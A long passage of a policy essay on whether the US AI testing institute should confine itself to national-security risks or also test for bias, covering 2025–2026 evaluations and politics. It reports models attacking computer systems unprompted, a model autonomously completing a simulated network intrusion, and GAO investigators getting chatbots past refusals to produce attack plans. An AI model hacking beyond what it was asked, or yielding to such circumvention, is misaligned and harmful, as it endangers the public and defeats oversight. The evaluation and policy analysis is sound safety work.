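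If a "demonstrable" risk is one that AI has been shown to increase, this trial does not show that biosecurity qualifies. The Commerce Department also could not have relied on the trial, because the laboratory work began about three weeks after the department's statement. Biosecurity fits better if "demonstrable" means only that researchers can measure AI's effect on the risk. The trial shows that they can measure how much a model helps, and they could repeat the measurement with later models.

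The evidence is stronger for cybersecurity. UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attacker has to explore the network, steal passwords or other credentials, and use them to move from one machine to the next. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones so that testers can score partial progress. UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it.

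In April 2026 the institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulated network, which represented industrial control equipment. It got stuck in that network's ordinary office systems, so the failure doesn't reveal much about its ability to attack the machinery.

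The testers had told the model, Mythos Preview, to attack and given it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access, but that its performance against good defences was uncertain.

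This claim needs fewer assumptions than one about biological weapons, because the simulated network runs the same sort of software as a real one and the model carried out the attack itself instead of advising a beginner in a laboratory. But the test had no comparison group of human attackers working without the model, so it clearly demonstrates an ability without measuring how much that ability adds to the attacks criminals already make.

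Some risks missing from the 2025 examples, such as system autonomy and bias, can meet the same standard. A model that works through a 32-step attack without human help has shown a fair amount of autonomy. The British institute's test for bias in career advice included a comparison group, and anyone could repeat it on the next model.

The network test demonstrated an attack only on a simulated company, and the career test measured only the advice given to invented teenagers. If the simulated attack makes cyber risk demonstrable, the disparity in advice makes bias demonstrable too. Requiring a risk to be "demonstrable" may still exclude fears that nobody knows how to test, but the restriction to "national security" is what explains why the institute should test for biological weapons and not for bias. A biological attack could be far worse than poor career advice, and that may well be a good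 reason to test for it first, but greater severity doesn't make a risk more demonstrable.

### Borderline cases

Persuasion is hard to classify. The British founding paper counted it both as a tool for malicious actors and as a societal risk, but the 2025 list doesn't mention it. Hong and colleagues count political persuasion among the subjects on which randomised trials of AI have already been informative, so the difficulty is not in testing it. The Biden administration warned that misuse of AI could "undermine democratic institutions and processes". A foreign campaign to mislead American voters with AI would therefore fit the ordinary idea of a national-security threat, but an American chatbot that talks an American user into a bad decision would not. The category covers persuasion by a hostile state, and perhaps by a terrorist group, but not most of the AI persuasion that people are likely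 to encounter.

National-security risks include foreign influence through the models themselves, but only for some models. The U.S. Department of Commerce told the institute to look for "malign foreign influence arising from use of adversaries' AI systems", including back doors and other "covert, malicious behavior". OpenAI had asked for much the same in March. The Action Plan went further and had the institute evaluate Chinese frontier models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. That is a propensity test for political bias, and it counts as a national-security test because of the developer's nationality.

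Security testing also covers American models. The Commerce Department wanted the institute to find vulnerabilities in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad", and the institute has done so. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) reported that both companies had made concrete security improvements as a result of the institute's work with its British counterpart. The remit would therefore cover a back door that a spy had planted in an American model, but probably not a slant that the model's own developers had given it, deliberately or not.

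Attacks by conventional means raise a different problem, because both official lists sort threats largely by weapon. In spring 2026 GAO investigators posed as ordinary users and asked four popular chatbots (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) for help planning attacks. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes the results without identifying which chatbot did what. Two chatbots supplied information for a vehicle bomb meant to kill many people, and named a hotel and a convention centre as targets. The other two supplied plans for damaging the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms, and named particular substations. Each plan took less than 12 hours. All four chatbots refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts at some point, but the investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques.

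Experts who reviewed the plans thought they would largely work. A bomb squad commander confirmed that one of the bombs would detonate, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. But the investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, as MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports, so the tests don't isolate what the chatbots contributed. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the four products. The tests show that a determined user could get this kind of help in early 2026, but they didn't measure how much harder the planning would have been with a search engine.

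The GAO treated the bomb as a national-security risk and the firearms attack on the grid as economic harm. Neither weapon is among the Commerce Department's examples. The Action Plan includes explosives, so it covers the bomb. Neither list covers the firearms attack, although losing electricity affects a town the same way whether the attacker used a rifle or malicious software. The GAO's investigators combined the two kinds of harm in their conclusion, writing that malicious users of the plans could have caused "grave harm to the security and economy of the country", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*.

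If officials sorted threats by target instead, they could easily include the attack on the grid. The White House's new AI task force seems to be moving that way. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will examine risks to energy, transport, agriculture, financial services and the water supply, and its report will also cover civil liberties. This reported agenda belongs to the task force, not the institute, but it suggests that officials can readily widen the range of risks they consider relevant. Widening it would make a national-security remit less like the short list of threats that OpenAI and Google gave as examples.

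In all these cases a person intends the harm. Kevin Walsh, who directs the GAO's technology audits, told Cybernews that AI is making it easier for people to hurt one another and that "this isn't AI coming for us". A model that attacks a computer system without anyone asking it to, as some did in 2026, doesn't fit that description. The harm still falls within the category, since a break-in at a power company is a cybersecurity matter whoever or whatever began it. The cause is harder to place, because the Commerce Department asked for evaluations of "capabilities", and attacking unasked is a matter of propensity, or what a model tends to do.

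The 2024 memorandum would have covered this case somewhat better, because it listed the ability to carry out malicious behaviour autonomously. But it too referred to capabilities, so an institute could have complied by telling a model to attack and seeing how far it got, as the British testers did with Mythos Preview. That test can show that an unprompted attack would be dangerous, but not whether the model would start one.

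The 2025 wording allows the institute to run the missing test but doesn't require it to. The phrase "such as" lets the institute add risks, and cybersecurity is already an example. The companies that signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 took on part of the job themselves. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, they promised to work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as designers intended, and to keep their tools from hacking "in unintended ways".

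## The case for a narrow remit

The companies asked for national-security testing without setting out a full argument for leaving other tests out. Their submissions contain parts of one, and a sympathetic reader can fill in the rest. It has six premises:

1. A small institute should work where it adds most. (No company wrote this, but the argument can't start without it.)
2. A government adds most where a test needs classified knowledge, secure facilities or legal authority. (Google and the Frontier Model Forum wrote this about knowledge. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for the facilities.)
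3. Tests for CBRN and cyber threats need these things. (Google named both. The forum named CBRN and "related" issues.)
4. These threats are also the gravest harms, and the easiest to measure without disputes about values. (Anthropic and the forum stressed how grave they are. The reader has to supply the rest.)
5. Companies, courts and sector regulators already deal with the other harms. (Google argued for relying on existing sector rules, but drew no conclusion about testing.)
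6. A narrow scope keeps burdens low and political support broad. (OpenAI argued for low burdens. The reader has to supply the political support.)

The first four premises don't support the conclusion that the institute should test only for CBRN and cyber threats. They rank risks, which is a reason to test for some before others but not to rule any out. To rule out the other tests, a defender of the narrow remit has to show either that they would add nothing because somebody else already does the work, or that they would damage the security testing.

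A small testing body has good reason to choose its work carefully. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that the British institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and that the American one has substantially fewer resources. But Congress can change the American institute's size, and Anthropic wanted the government to have more testers and more computing power. If the institute grows, limited resources become a weaker reason for leaving out any particular test.

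### What only the government knows

The best evidence that a government can add something unique to AI testing comes from work on nuclear risks. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. An NNSA official described testing AI for nuclear and radiological risks as a "national security imperative", according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). A company can't easily do this testing alone because its staff don't know nuclear secrets and may therefore be unable to tell a dangerous answer from a confident wrong one.

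According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year trying to draw dangerous answers out of Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an innocent one about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic. The company's staff used it to build a classifier, a program that labels conversations automatically, much as a spam filter labels email.

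Checking the classifier was awkward because NNSA had to keep secrets and Anthropic had to protect users' data. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic refined the classifier and repeated the cycle.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The developers used a little over 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only about 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4%, even though the test produced no false alarms. Almost every real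 conversation is harmless, so at that rate false alarms would far outnumber the few serious cases.

The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real conversations. It flagged conversations about news from the Middle East, and Anthropic needed a second step, summarising several flagged conversations together, to recognise these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real use.

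The division of labour matters more to the argument about remit than the classifier's exact accuracy. Anthropic could build the classifier, but it needed a list from NNSA that it could not have written itself.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, has a background in nuclear safety and thinks the whole project is "security theater". According to the AI Now Institute, she argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier serves no purpose. This is a serious objection to the classifier but a weaker one to the testing, because a model might piece together something sensitive from public physics, and only a person who knows the secrets can tell whether it has. NNSA's testers presumably have a view on this after a year of trying, but Anthropic's account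 of the project doesn't include their findings.

The nuclear work is also evidence about the government as a whole rather than the Commerce Department's institute, because the people with the classified knowledge worked for the Energy Department, which already had the job of testing for nuclear risks. If classified knowledge decides who should run a test, the Energy Department should run the nuclear ones, and any advantage the institute has must lie elsewhere.

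Access to such expertise can also be fragile. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company.

The need for secure facilities is easier to defend. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists, as an open research question, how developers can run sensitive evaluations without leaking classified data, and suggests government hardware in secure buildings as one answer. Some tests also require examining a model's inner workings. Merlin Stein and others think public auditors with security clearances should run these tests when the risks are critical, according to *International Agreements on AI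 Safety* (2025).

Legal authority is the weakest part of the claim, because the American institute has none over developers and most of the companies wanted testing to stay voluntary. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing to be insufficient as the disadvantages of openness grow (CNAS 2025). That is a reason to give the institute more power, but legal authority can't count as one of its existing advantages.

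Biology fits the argument less well than nuclear weapons do, and cybersecurity fits it even less well. The laboratory trial with beginners relied on standard techniques and a randomised comparison, neither of which is secret. The British testers published a description of their simulated network attack. When the American and British institutes found security problems in OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, NIST credited scientists who had expertise in machine learning and cybersecurity, and private firms employ such scientists too. Intelligence agencies may still know which attacks a hostile state is preparing, which can help testers decide what to look for, but testers could run a cyber test without that knowledge.

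### An advantage that needs no secrets

The institutes that found those problems also had the advantage of not selling the models. *Data-Centric Governance* (2023) explains why this matters more for AI than for most products. A company in a hurry to release a product will press its own testers to approve it early. An AI developer can also often get an excellent score on a test by training the model on the test questions, whereas a properly built car crash test is hard to cheat. Because publishing the questions ruins the test, the paper proposes independent "evaluation authorities" that keep them secret.

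An independent public tester would have to keep its test questions secret, but it would not need access to state secrets. It would be as useful in testing for discrimination as for nerve-agent risks, because a developer may be tempted to test its own models too leniently in either case. An argument for public testing based on independence therefore supports a wider remit than one based on classified knowledge.

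A government institute is better placed than most outsiders to test AI models independently. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe models without permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. A university group studying bias has to work around these restrictions, whereas an institute with signed agreements gets the model before release.

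A defender can reply that independent testers don't have to work for the government. Google wanted officials to help build a private evaluation industry, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies pay for independent evaluations without choosing the evaluator. It also warns that political and ideological conflicts of interest are harder to identify and contain than financial ones. Officials testing whether a chatbot treats men and women fairly could face such a conflict, because they work for a president who may have strong opinions about the answer.

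A government institute can be independent of AI developers and still be subject to political influence. This is probably the best reason to keep such an institute away from contested social questions, but it appears in none of the four submissions. It is not decisive, because the government already tests Chinese models for agreement with Communist Party talking points, which is also political, and private evaluators have their own difficulties with access, money and shared standards.

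### Grave harms and easily measured harms

The claim that CBRN and cyber threats are both the gravest harms and the easiest to measure joins two properties that often come apart.

The severity of national-security risks is the stronger half of the case for a narrow remit. An engineered pandemic would clearly be worse than almost anything a biased chatbot could do. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, writes that equipping the government to guard against these risks "should be a bipartisan priority". Center for AI Policy's *Response to OSTP RFI* makes national-security audits of advanced AI its first priority.

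The Center for Democracy & Technology objects that these harms are mostly still to come. CDT (2025) contrasts "prospective" risks from weapons with the "current, ongoing" risks of privacy harms, discrimination and systems that don't work. To compare them, an institute has to multiply each harm's severity by its likelihood, and nobody has a reliable figure for the likelihood of an AI-assisted pandemic. A defender of the narrow remit can reply that even a very small chance of millions of deaths outweighs a great deal of bad advice. That reply is fair for pandemics but less convincing for cyberattacks, which range from a stolen password to a regional blackout and are mostly far less severe than the worst case.

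Ranking the risks by how easy they are to measure gives a different order, because the bias test was much easier to run. The British test of career advice needed only a model and some invented teenagers, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks and left its main question open.

Defenders of a narrow remit also argue that security tests avoid disputes about values, and they have a point. Suppose a model recommends loans for 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, and the second group has lower incomes. One tester reports a gap of ten percentage points. Another compares only applicants with the same income and finds no gap. Both findings are accurate, and choosing between them means deciding what fairness requires.

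CDT acknowledges that different measures of a quality such as fairness lead to different interpretations of the same system, but sees this as a reason for NIST to help people choose and check their measures. Small businesses that buy AI tools, in particular, can't be expected to do this alone.

Security testing also involves value judgments. A nuclear classifier that is too cautious blocks help with legitimate engineering coursework, and one that is too permissive may let somebody get help building a weapon. Officials and developers must decide how much of one error to accept to avoid the other, but they mostly do so after the test, when they choose how to respond to the result. With fairness, people disagree earlier, about what to measure. This is a good reason for a public body to begin with tests of dangerous abilities, but it doesn't rule out publishing two fairness measures side by side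 and letting readers choose.

### Harms left to somebody else

If other bodies already deal with discrimination and similar harms, the institute would waste money by duplicating their work. Google came closest to arguing this. It pointed out that autocorrect doesn't pose the same risks as a medical tool in an emergency room, and concluded that governments should regulate particular applications, build on each sector's existing rules, and intervene directly only where "demonstrably necessary". According to Just Security, Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, similarly wrote that federal statutes already cover many AI applications.

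This argument makes a lot of sense because a banking regulator knows what fair lending requires and can look at actual loans, while a testing institute can only test a general-purpose model on hypothetical borrowers.

However, a law can prohibit discrimination without providing a way to detect it. A bank can examine its own loan decisions, but it may be unable to tell whether a problem comes from the model it bought or from its own instructions to the model. As Google noted, the developer often can't see what the customer is doing. The bank and the developer can each reasonably expect the other to check. If the fault is in the model, it may recur in every product built on that model. A tester with early access could find it once, so that each customer wouldn't have to discover it separately.

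The premise also conflicts with the rest of the argument. If a company's own work is a reason for the institute to stay away from bias, the same reasoning should apply to weapons risks, which some companies also work on extensively. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) sets out the company's case that its protections against CBRN misuse meet its own stricter standard. The company withheld some details from the public version, partly because they could help attackers, so outsiders can't fully check that case. CNAS also argues that the private sector lacks national-security expertise. Company testing therefore reduces what a public test adds but doesn't eliminate it, and the size of the reduction can change where the institute should spend its money.

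### Dividing an invented budget

In an example with invented numbers, an institute has $10 million to divide among testing AI for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and biased advice. Severity is the harm expected each year without public testing, in arbitrary points. The reduction is the share of that harm that the first $1 million of public testing would remove. Multiplying severity by the reduction gives the value of that first $1 million.

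| Risk | Severity | Reduction from the first $1 million | Value of the first $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 1,000 points | 1% | 10 points |
| Cyberattacks | 400 points | 1.5% | 6 points |
| Biased advice | 100 points | 3% | 3 points |

If every additional million reduced harm as much as the first, the institute should spend all ten million on testing for biological-weapons risks. That would remove 100 points of harm, compared with about 63 if it split the money evenly. But it would leave nothing for testing cyberattack risks, so the argument supports a narrower remit than the companies wanted.

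It's more realistic to assume that the first tests find the most obvious problems and later ones find less. If each further million spent on the same risk is worth a quarter less than the one before, the best division is $5 million for biological weapons, $4 million for cyberattacks and $1 million for biased advice. If officials banned the institute from testing for bias, it would lose only about 1% of the total benefit. On these numbers the security risks come first, and a defender of the narrow remit could fairly say that leaving out bias does very little damage.

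Now suppose the companies already test well for biological weapons, so that public testing adds only a tenth as much there. The first million spent on that risk is worth 1 point instead of 10. The best division becomes nothing for biological weapons, $6 million for cyberattacks and $4 million for biased advice. A ban on testing for bias would then reduce the benefit by about 16%. Biological weapons are still the most serious risk in the example, but another dollar of public testing does less to reduce it.

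That reversal depends on trusting the companies' tests. If the tests are poor, or if the companies have missed something that only NNSA or an intelligence agency would recognise, public testing may add far more than a tenth. An institute would have to run some weapons tests of its own to find out. It would also have to run some bias tests, because the 100 points in the table are a guess that it couldn't otherwise correct. Even an institute that ranks security risks first therefore has a reason to spend a little on other risks, if only to check the ranking.

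### Burdens and political support

The last premise, unlike the others, could justify testing only for national-security risks. If wider testing would drive companies away or make the institute lose political support, then testing for bias might reduce the amount of security testing it does.

The direct burden of a wider remit looks small. Developers already give the institute early versions of their models, and running a set of career-advice questions on one would add almost no expense. A published finding of bias could hurt them more, since it might end up in a lawsuit, and a company that takes part voluntarily can leave. This risk is real, but the evidence for it is thin. In 2026 Microsoft agreed to work with the American institute on tests that "probe unexpected behaviors", according to The Star's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* (2026). That phrase is vague,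 but it covers more than weapons.

Political support for keeping the institute was fairly broad in 2025, but supporters wanted different things from it. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, asked the administration to preserve the institute "but refocus" it. Hodan Omaar, a senior policy manager there, wanted it to provide foundational standards for AI governance, according to TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan*, so "refocus" did not necessarily mean security testing. The Center for AI and Digital Policy included algorithmic fairness among its ten points for the AI action plan, GovTech reports. A narrow remit might have kept more support than a wide one, but these submissions aren't enough to tell.

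### Testing in exchange for legal relief

OpenAI proposed a more ambitious way to keep burdens low: companies would voluntarily submit to testing in exchange for relief from state law. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, suggested in an interview that companies could work with the institute to review their models.

Supporters of preemption have a practical case. Alla Valente, an analyst at Forrester Research, told TechTarget that leaving AI to the states could produce 50 very different sets of rules. Developers sell much the same model in every state, so a single set of federal security tests could replace much duplicated work. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025) treats preemption as a matter of national security and economic strength as well as federalism, and notes that it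 could eliminate hundreds of pending state bills at once.

Broad preemption of state law would weaken the argument for a narrow federal remit, which is easiest to defend when other bodies, including state legislatures and regulators, remain free to deal with the harms it leaves out. Preemption would stop states from doing so just as the federal institute confined itself to weapons and cyberattacks. The same policy therefore can't rest on both the claim that others will handle discrimination and the promise of broad relief from state law. Jason Corso, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, warned in comments to TechTarget that if a federal framework leaves out safety, decisions about it fall to individual companies' technology chiefs.

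OpenAI's most specific wording described relief only from state rules on frontier model security, which would avoid this conflict. It is also possible to support the testing and reject the exchange. Bullock strongly favours federal evaluation of national-security risks, and he also praised the AI Action Plan for avoiding "overbroad and premature preemption" of nearly all state AI regulation. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip such preemption from a budget bill shortly before. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum asked for the testing without the relief. OpenAI itself had signed its agreement with the institute seven months before proposing the exchange, so the government would have been granting relief in return for something it was already getting. The best reply is that voluntary cooperation may not last, in which case some incentive might be worth offering.

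Companies could be offered a smaller legal benefit than preemption in return for testing. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that evaluators be free to report that they had too little evidence, so that a company can't pass by withholding information. Applied to OpenAI's proposal, that rule would mean that a company got no benefit just for taking part. *Data-Centric Governance* suggests a more modest benefit, which is to let a company sued over its product use an independent evaluation as evidence that it had taken proper care. A court would still decide how much weight to give that evidence, and state law would stay in place. A company with that protection might even want the institute to test for bias, because a good result could help it in a discrimination case.

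## How the narrow remit fitted the politics of 2025

In 2025 a company took little political risk by asking the Trump administration to test whether AI models could help people make biological weapons. Asking it to test for bias was more awkward, because the president used that word mainly for left-wing opinions he thought developers had built into their models. The order of events partly determines whether the companies adapted to this political climate or helped create it.

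### From January to June

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, the order that commissioned the AI Action Plan. In it he wrote that AI systems must be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", but he defined neither phrase, as GovTech noted that week. He also told officials to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's revoked order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of American AI dominance. The order doesn't mention the testing institute, but much of the institute's work fell within that review.

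Vice President JD Vance was more specific on 11 February, at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), one of his four main points was that AI must remain free from ideological bias and must not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship". He complained about European rules on online misinformation, arguing that protecting a child from a predator is very different from keeping an adult from an opinion that the government considers misinformation. Vance described bias as something the powerful do to other people's opinions, and did not mention models that treat one group of people worse than another.

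Some business groups welcomed the speech. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift" away from treating AI as inherently a safety issue.

Three days after the speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that his government's own institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team to study problems such as the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Kyle still said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. This is only partly true, because the institute had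 tested a model's career advice for bias. It had also invited grant applications on subjects such as bias in AI for the emergency services, according to *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025).

Kyle (2025) gave a fuller account ten days later in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He explained that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, for example through the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He also warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. Meyer had inferred from the announcement that the institute no longer seemed concerned about AI running out of control. The letter is fairly good evidence that he was wrong, and it shows that a government can remove bias from an institute's remit and still keep loss of control in it.

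Meyer also thought Britain was falling into "lockstep" with Trump. The timing fits, since both countries had refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration that week. But Britain acted almost four months before the Commerce Department narrowed the American institute's remit, so it can't have been copying that decision.

The next American change came in early March, when NIST sent a new research agreement to outside researchers in the consortium that worked with the institute. According to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*, NIST instructed them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives. The previous agreement had encouraged them to find and fix discriminatory behaviour relating to gender, race, age and economic inequality. This account is secondhand, but *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay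 of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) separately reported that the president's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. The agreement governed the partners' research, not the institute's own tests of frontier models.

Pressure also came from outside the government. On 7 March Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative Christian legal group, requested the institute's documents from January 2023 until Trump's inauguration that contained "misinformation", "harmful bias" and similar terms. Staff who had written about discrimination in AI now had to expect hostile readers to go through their work.

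On 3 June the Commerce Department renamed the institute and told it to focus on "demonstrable risks". The department also gave it the diplomatic job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described the change as a pivot toward national security and deregulation. Those two aims were compatible as long as testing remained voluntary. CIO Dive reported that two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, responded favourably.

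### Two meanings of bias

"Bias" can mean that a model discriminates, for example by giving worse career advice to girls than to boys, or that its answers favor one side in politics. A model can pass a test for either kind and fail a test for the other. Testers look for discrimination by changing a detail such as the user's sex and seeing whether the answer changes. They look for political slant by asking about contested subjects and judging whether the answers are fair to each side.

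In *America's AI Action Plan* of 23 July 2025, the White House reduced the government's attention to the first problem and increased it for the second. Both changes appear under a heading about free speech and American values. The plan, whose full text is in the AGORA policy database as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), recommended that NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to finding and managing the risks of AI, "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". It also recommended that the government buy frontier language models only from developers who keep them "free from top-down ideological bias".

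The plan doesn't identify discrimination as a problem the government wants to measure. However, it leaves civil-rights law alone and doesn't require NIST to delete the word "discrimination". It also calls for NIST to publish guidance that would help agencies run their own evaluations of AI, including for "compliance with existing law". An agency that enforces a law against discrimination could reasonably use that guidance to test for it.

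Trump gave his own definition the same day, in the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). He named "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) as one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI and gave three examples. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that nobody should "misgender" a person, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

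The second example is discrimination in the ordinary sense, and a competent bias test in 2023 would have caught it. Trump also included "discrimination on the basis of race or sex" in his definition of DEI, so an official reading the order literally could apply it to a model that treats women or Black users worse. Discrimination therefore stayed on the agenda, but as one item in a list of ideological faults, alongside "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", that under the order developers should keep out of models.

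The neutrality rule shows how far this is from the older meaning. Developers who sell to the government must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. Most discrimination by language models isn't intentional. If a model recommends engineering to boys more often than to girls because its training text does, the developer hasn't broken the rule, because nobody encoded a judgment. But if the developer then trains the model to recommend engineering equally often, an unsympathetic official might call that "manipulation of racial or sexual representation", which is part of Trump's definition of DEI. A supplier could conclude that correcting the disparity is riskier than leaving it alone.

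The order applies only to federal purchases of language models. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market. He was harsher in his speech at the signing, where he complained about "woke Marxist lunacy" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). A supplier can satisfy the order's neutrality rule by disclosing its ideological judgments, for instance in the standing instructions it gives the model or in its own evaluations. The order gives the testing institute no role in checking these disclosures. The rule is thus looser than Michigan Public (2025) suggests when it describes the order as a ban on contracts with companies whose chatbots display partisan bias.

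The government would therefore address political slant in American models through its purchasing contracts. The institute was to look for slant only in Chinese models, by testing whether they repeated Communist Party talking points. Brookings, a Washington think tank, objected that the new policy itself sounded like top-down censorship. That objection has some force against the purchasing rule, because officials have to decide which judgments count as ideological, but less against publishing a test of a Chinese model, since that doesn't force anyone to change anything.

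The rest of the plan's testing provisions were much closer to what the companies had requested. The institute would lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, working with the developers and with agencies that have expertise in weapons and cyberattacks. It would keep those evaluations up to date, and federal agencies, including the institute, would prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. The plan also gave a reason for testing American models that didn't depend on distrust of the companies that made them. Because the United States leads in AI, the dangers in its best models are likely to be "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. On this view, testing Claude or ChatGPT also helps the government learn what rival states will be able to do.

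### How the companies made their case

The submissions of March 2025 fitted these politics in wording as well as content. Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, opened the covering letter to the company's submission with a quotation from Trump's January order, which he slightly misquoted, writing "global dominance" instead of "global AI dominance". The company asked for "the freedom to innovate in the national interest", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reports, and in its own summary OpenAI (2025) wrote of protecting people's "freedom of intelligence", meaning freedom to use and benefit from AI. The Washington Times (2025) presented the proposals as a "freedom-focused" agenda to counter China.

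Concern about China appeared in nearly every submission that Just Security reviewed, including those from think tanks with no products to sell. Respondents differed in how much they tried to justify with it. OpenAI argued that letting developers train on copyrighted work was a "matter of national security", because Chinese competitors would use such material anyway. Google asked for a single national framework for frontier models, including preemption of state laws, that would protect national security while helping American AI to thrive. The companies therefore used "national security" both to describe what the government should test for and to justify legal advantages that had little to do with testing.

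At least one business group, the Business Roundtable, did mention bias. It asked for better access to government data, partly because this would help developers produce more representative and less biased models, and it named fairness among the democratic values that American-led standards should promote. Political caution may explain why the AI developers wrote nothing similar, but the Roundtable's submission shows that a business lobby could mention the subject in a carefully chosen context. The Roundtable treated bias as a weakness in the data and did not ask a federal institute to look for discrimination in a company's product.

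### Adaptation, continuity or influence

The match between the companies' requests and the government's policy has three plausible explanations. The companies may have adapted to the new government, repeated a view they already held, or helped to write the policy. More than one explanation can be true of the same submission.

Adaptation to the politics of 2025 explains the companies' language well. Trump's order came seven weeks before OpenAI quoted it, and Vance's speech came just over three weeks before Anthropic's reply. OpenAI's requests had changed too. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for AI regulation many times (Fortune, 2025), and now the company wanted protection from state AI bills. OpenAI could consistently want one federal rule and object to fifty state ones, but it was offering a voluntary federal framework, which is much weaker than a rule.

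Adaptation explains less of Anthropic's behaviour. When the Action Plan came out, Anthropic criticised the administration for letting Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, and said the plan should have done more to make developers report publicly on their safety testing. It also continued to oppose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A company that only wanted to please the White House would have done none of this. But Anthropic did encourage the institute to focus on "the most unique and acute national security risks". In March it had asked for national-security testing without ranking it against other kinds, so this was a step toward a narrower remit. Anthropic took that step after the government had chosen a narrower remit itself. The quoted phrase could also mean only that some security risks deserve more attention than others.

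The choice of risks mostly predates the administration. Companies were already working with the government on tests for weapons and cyberattacks in 2024, and Biden's national-security memorandum that October listed much the same threats. GovTech reports that before the new administration took office, experts expected it to do less about discrimination and more about cybersecurity. But continuity doesn't explain the exclusions, because Biden's memorandum also asked the institute to consider discrimination where appropriate.

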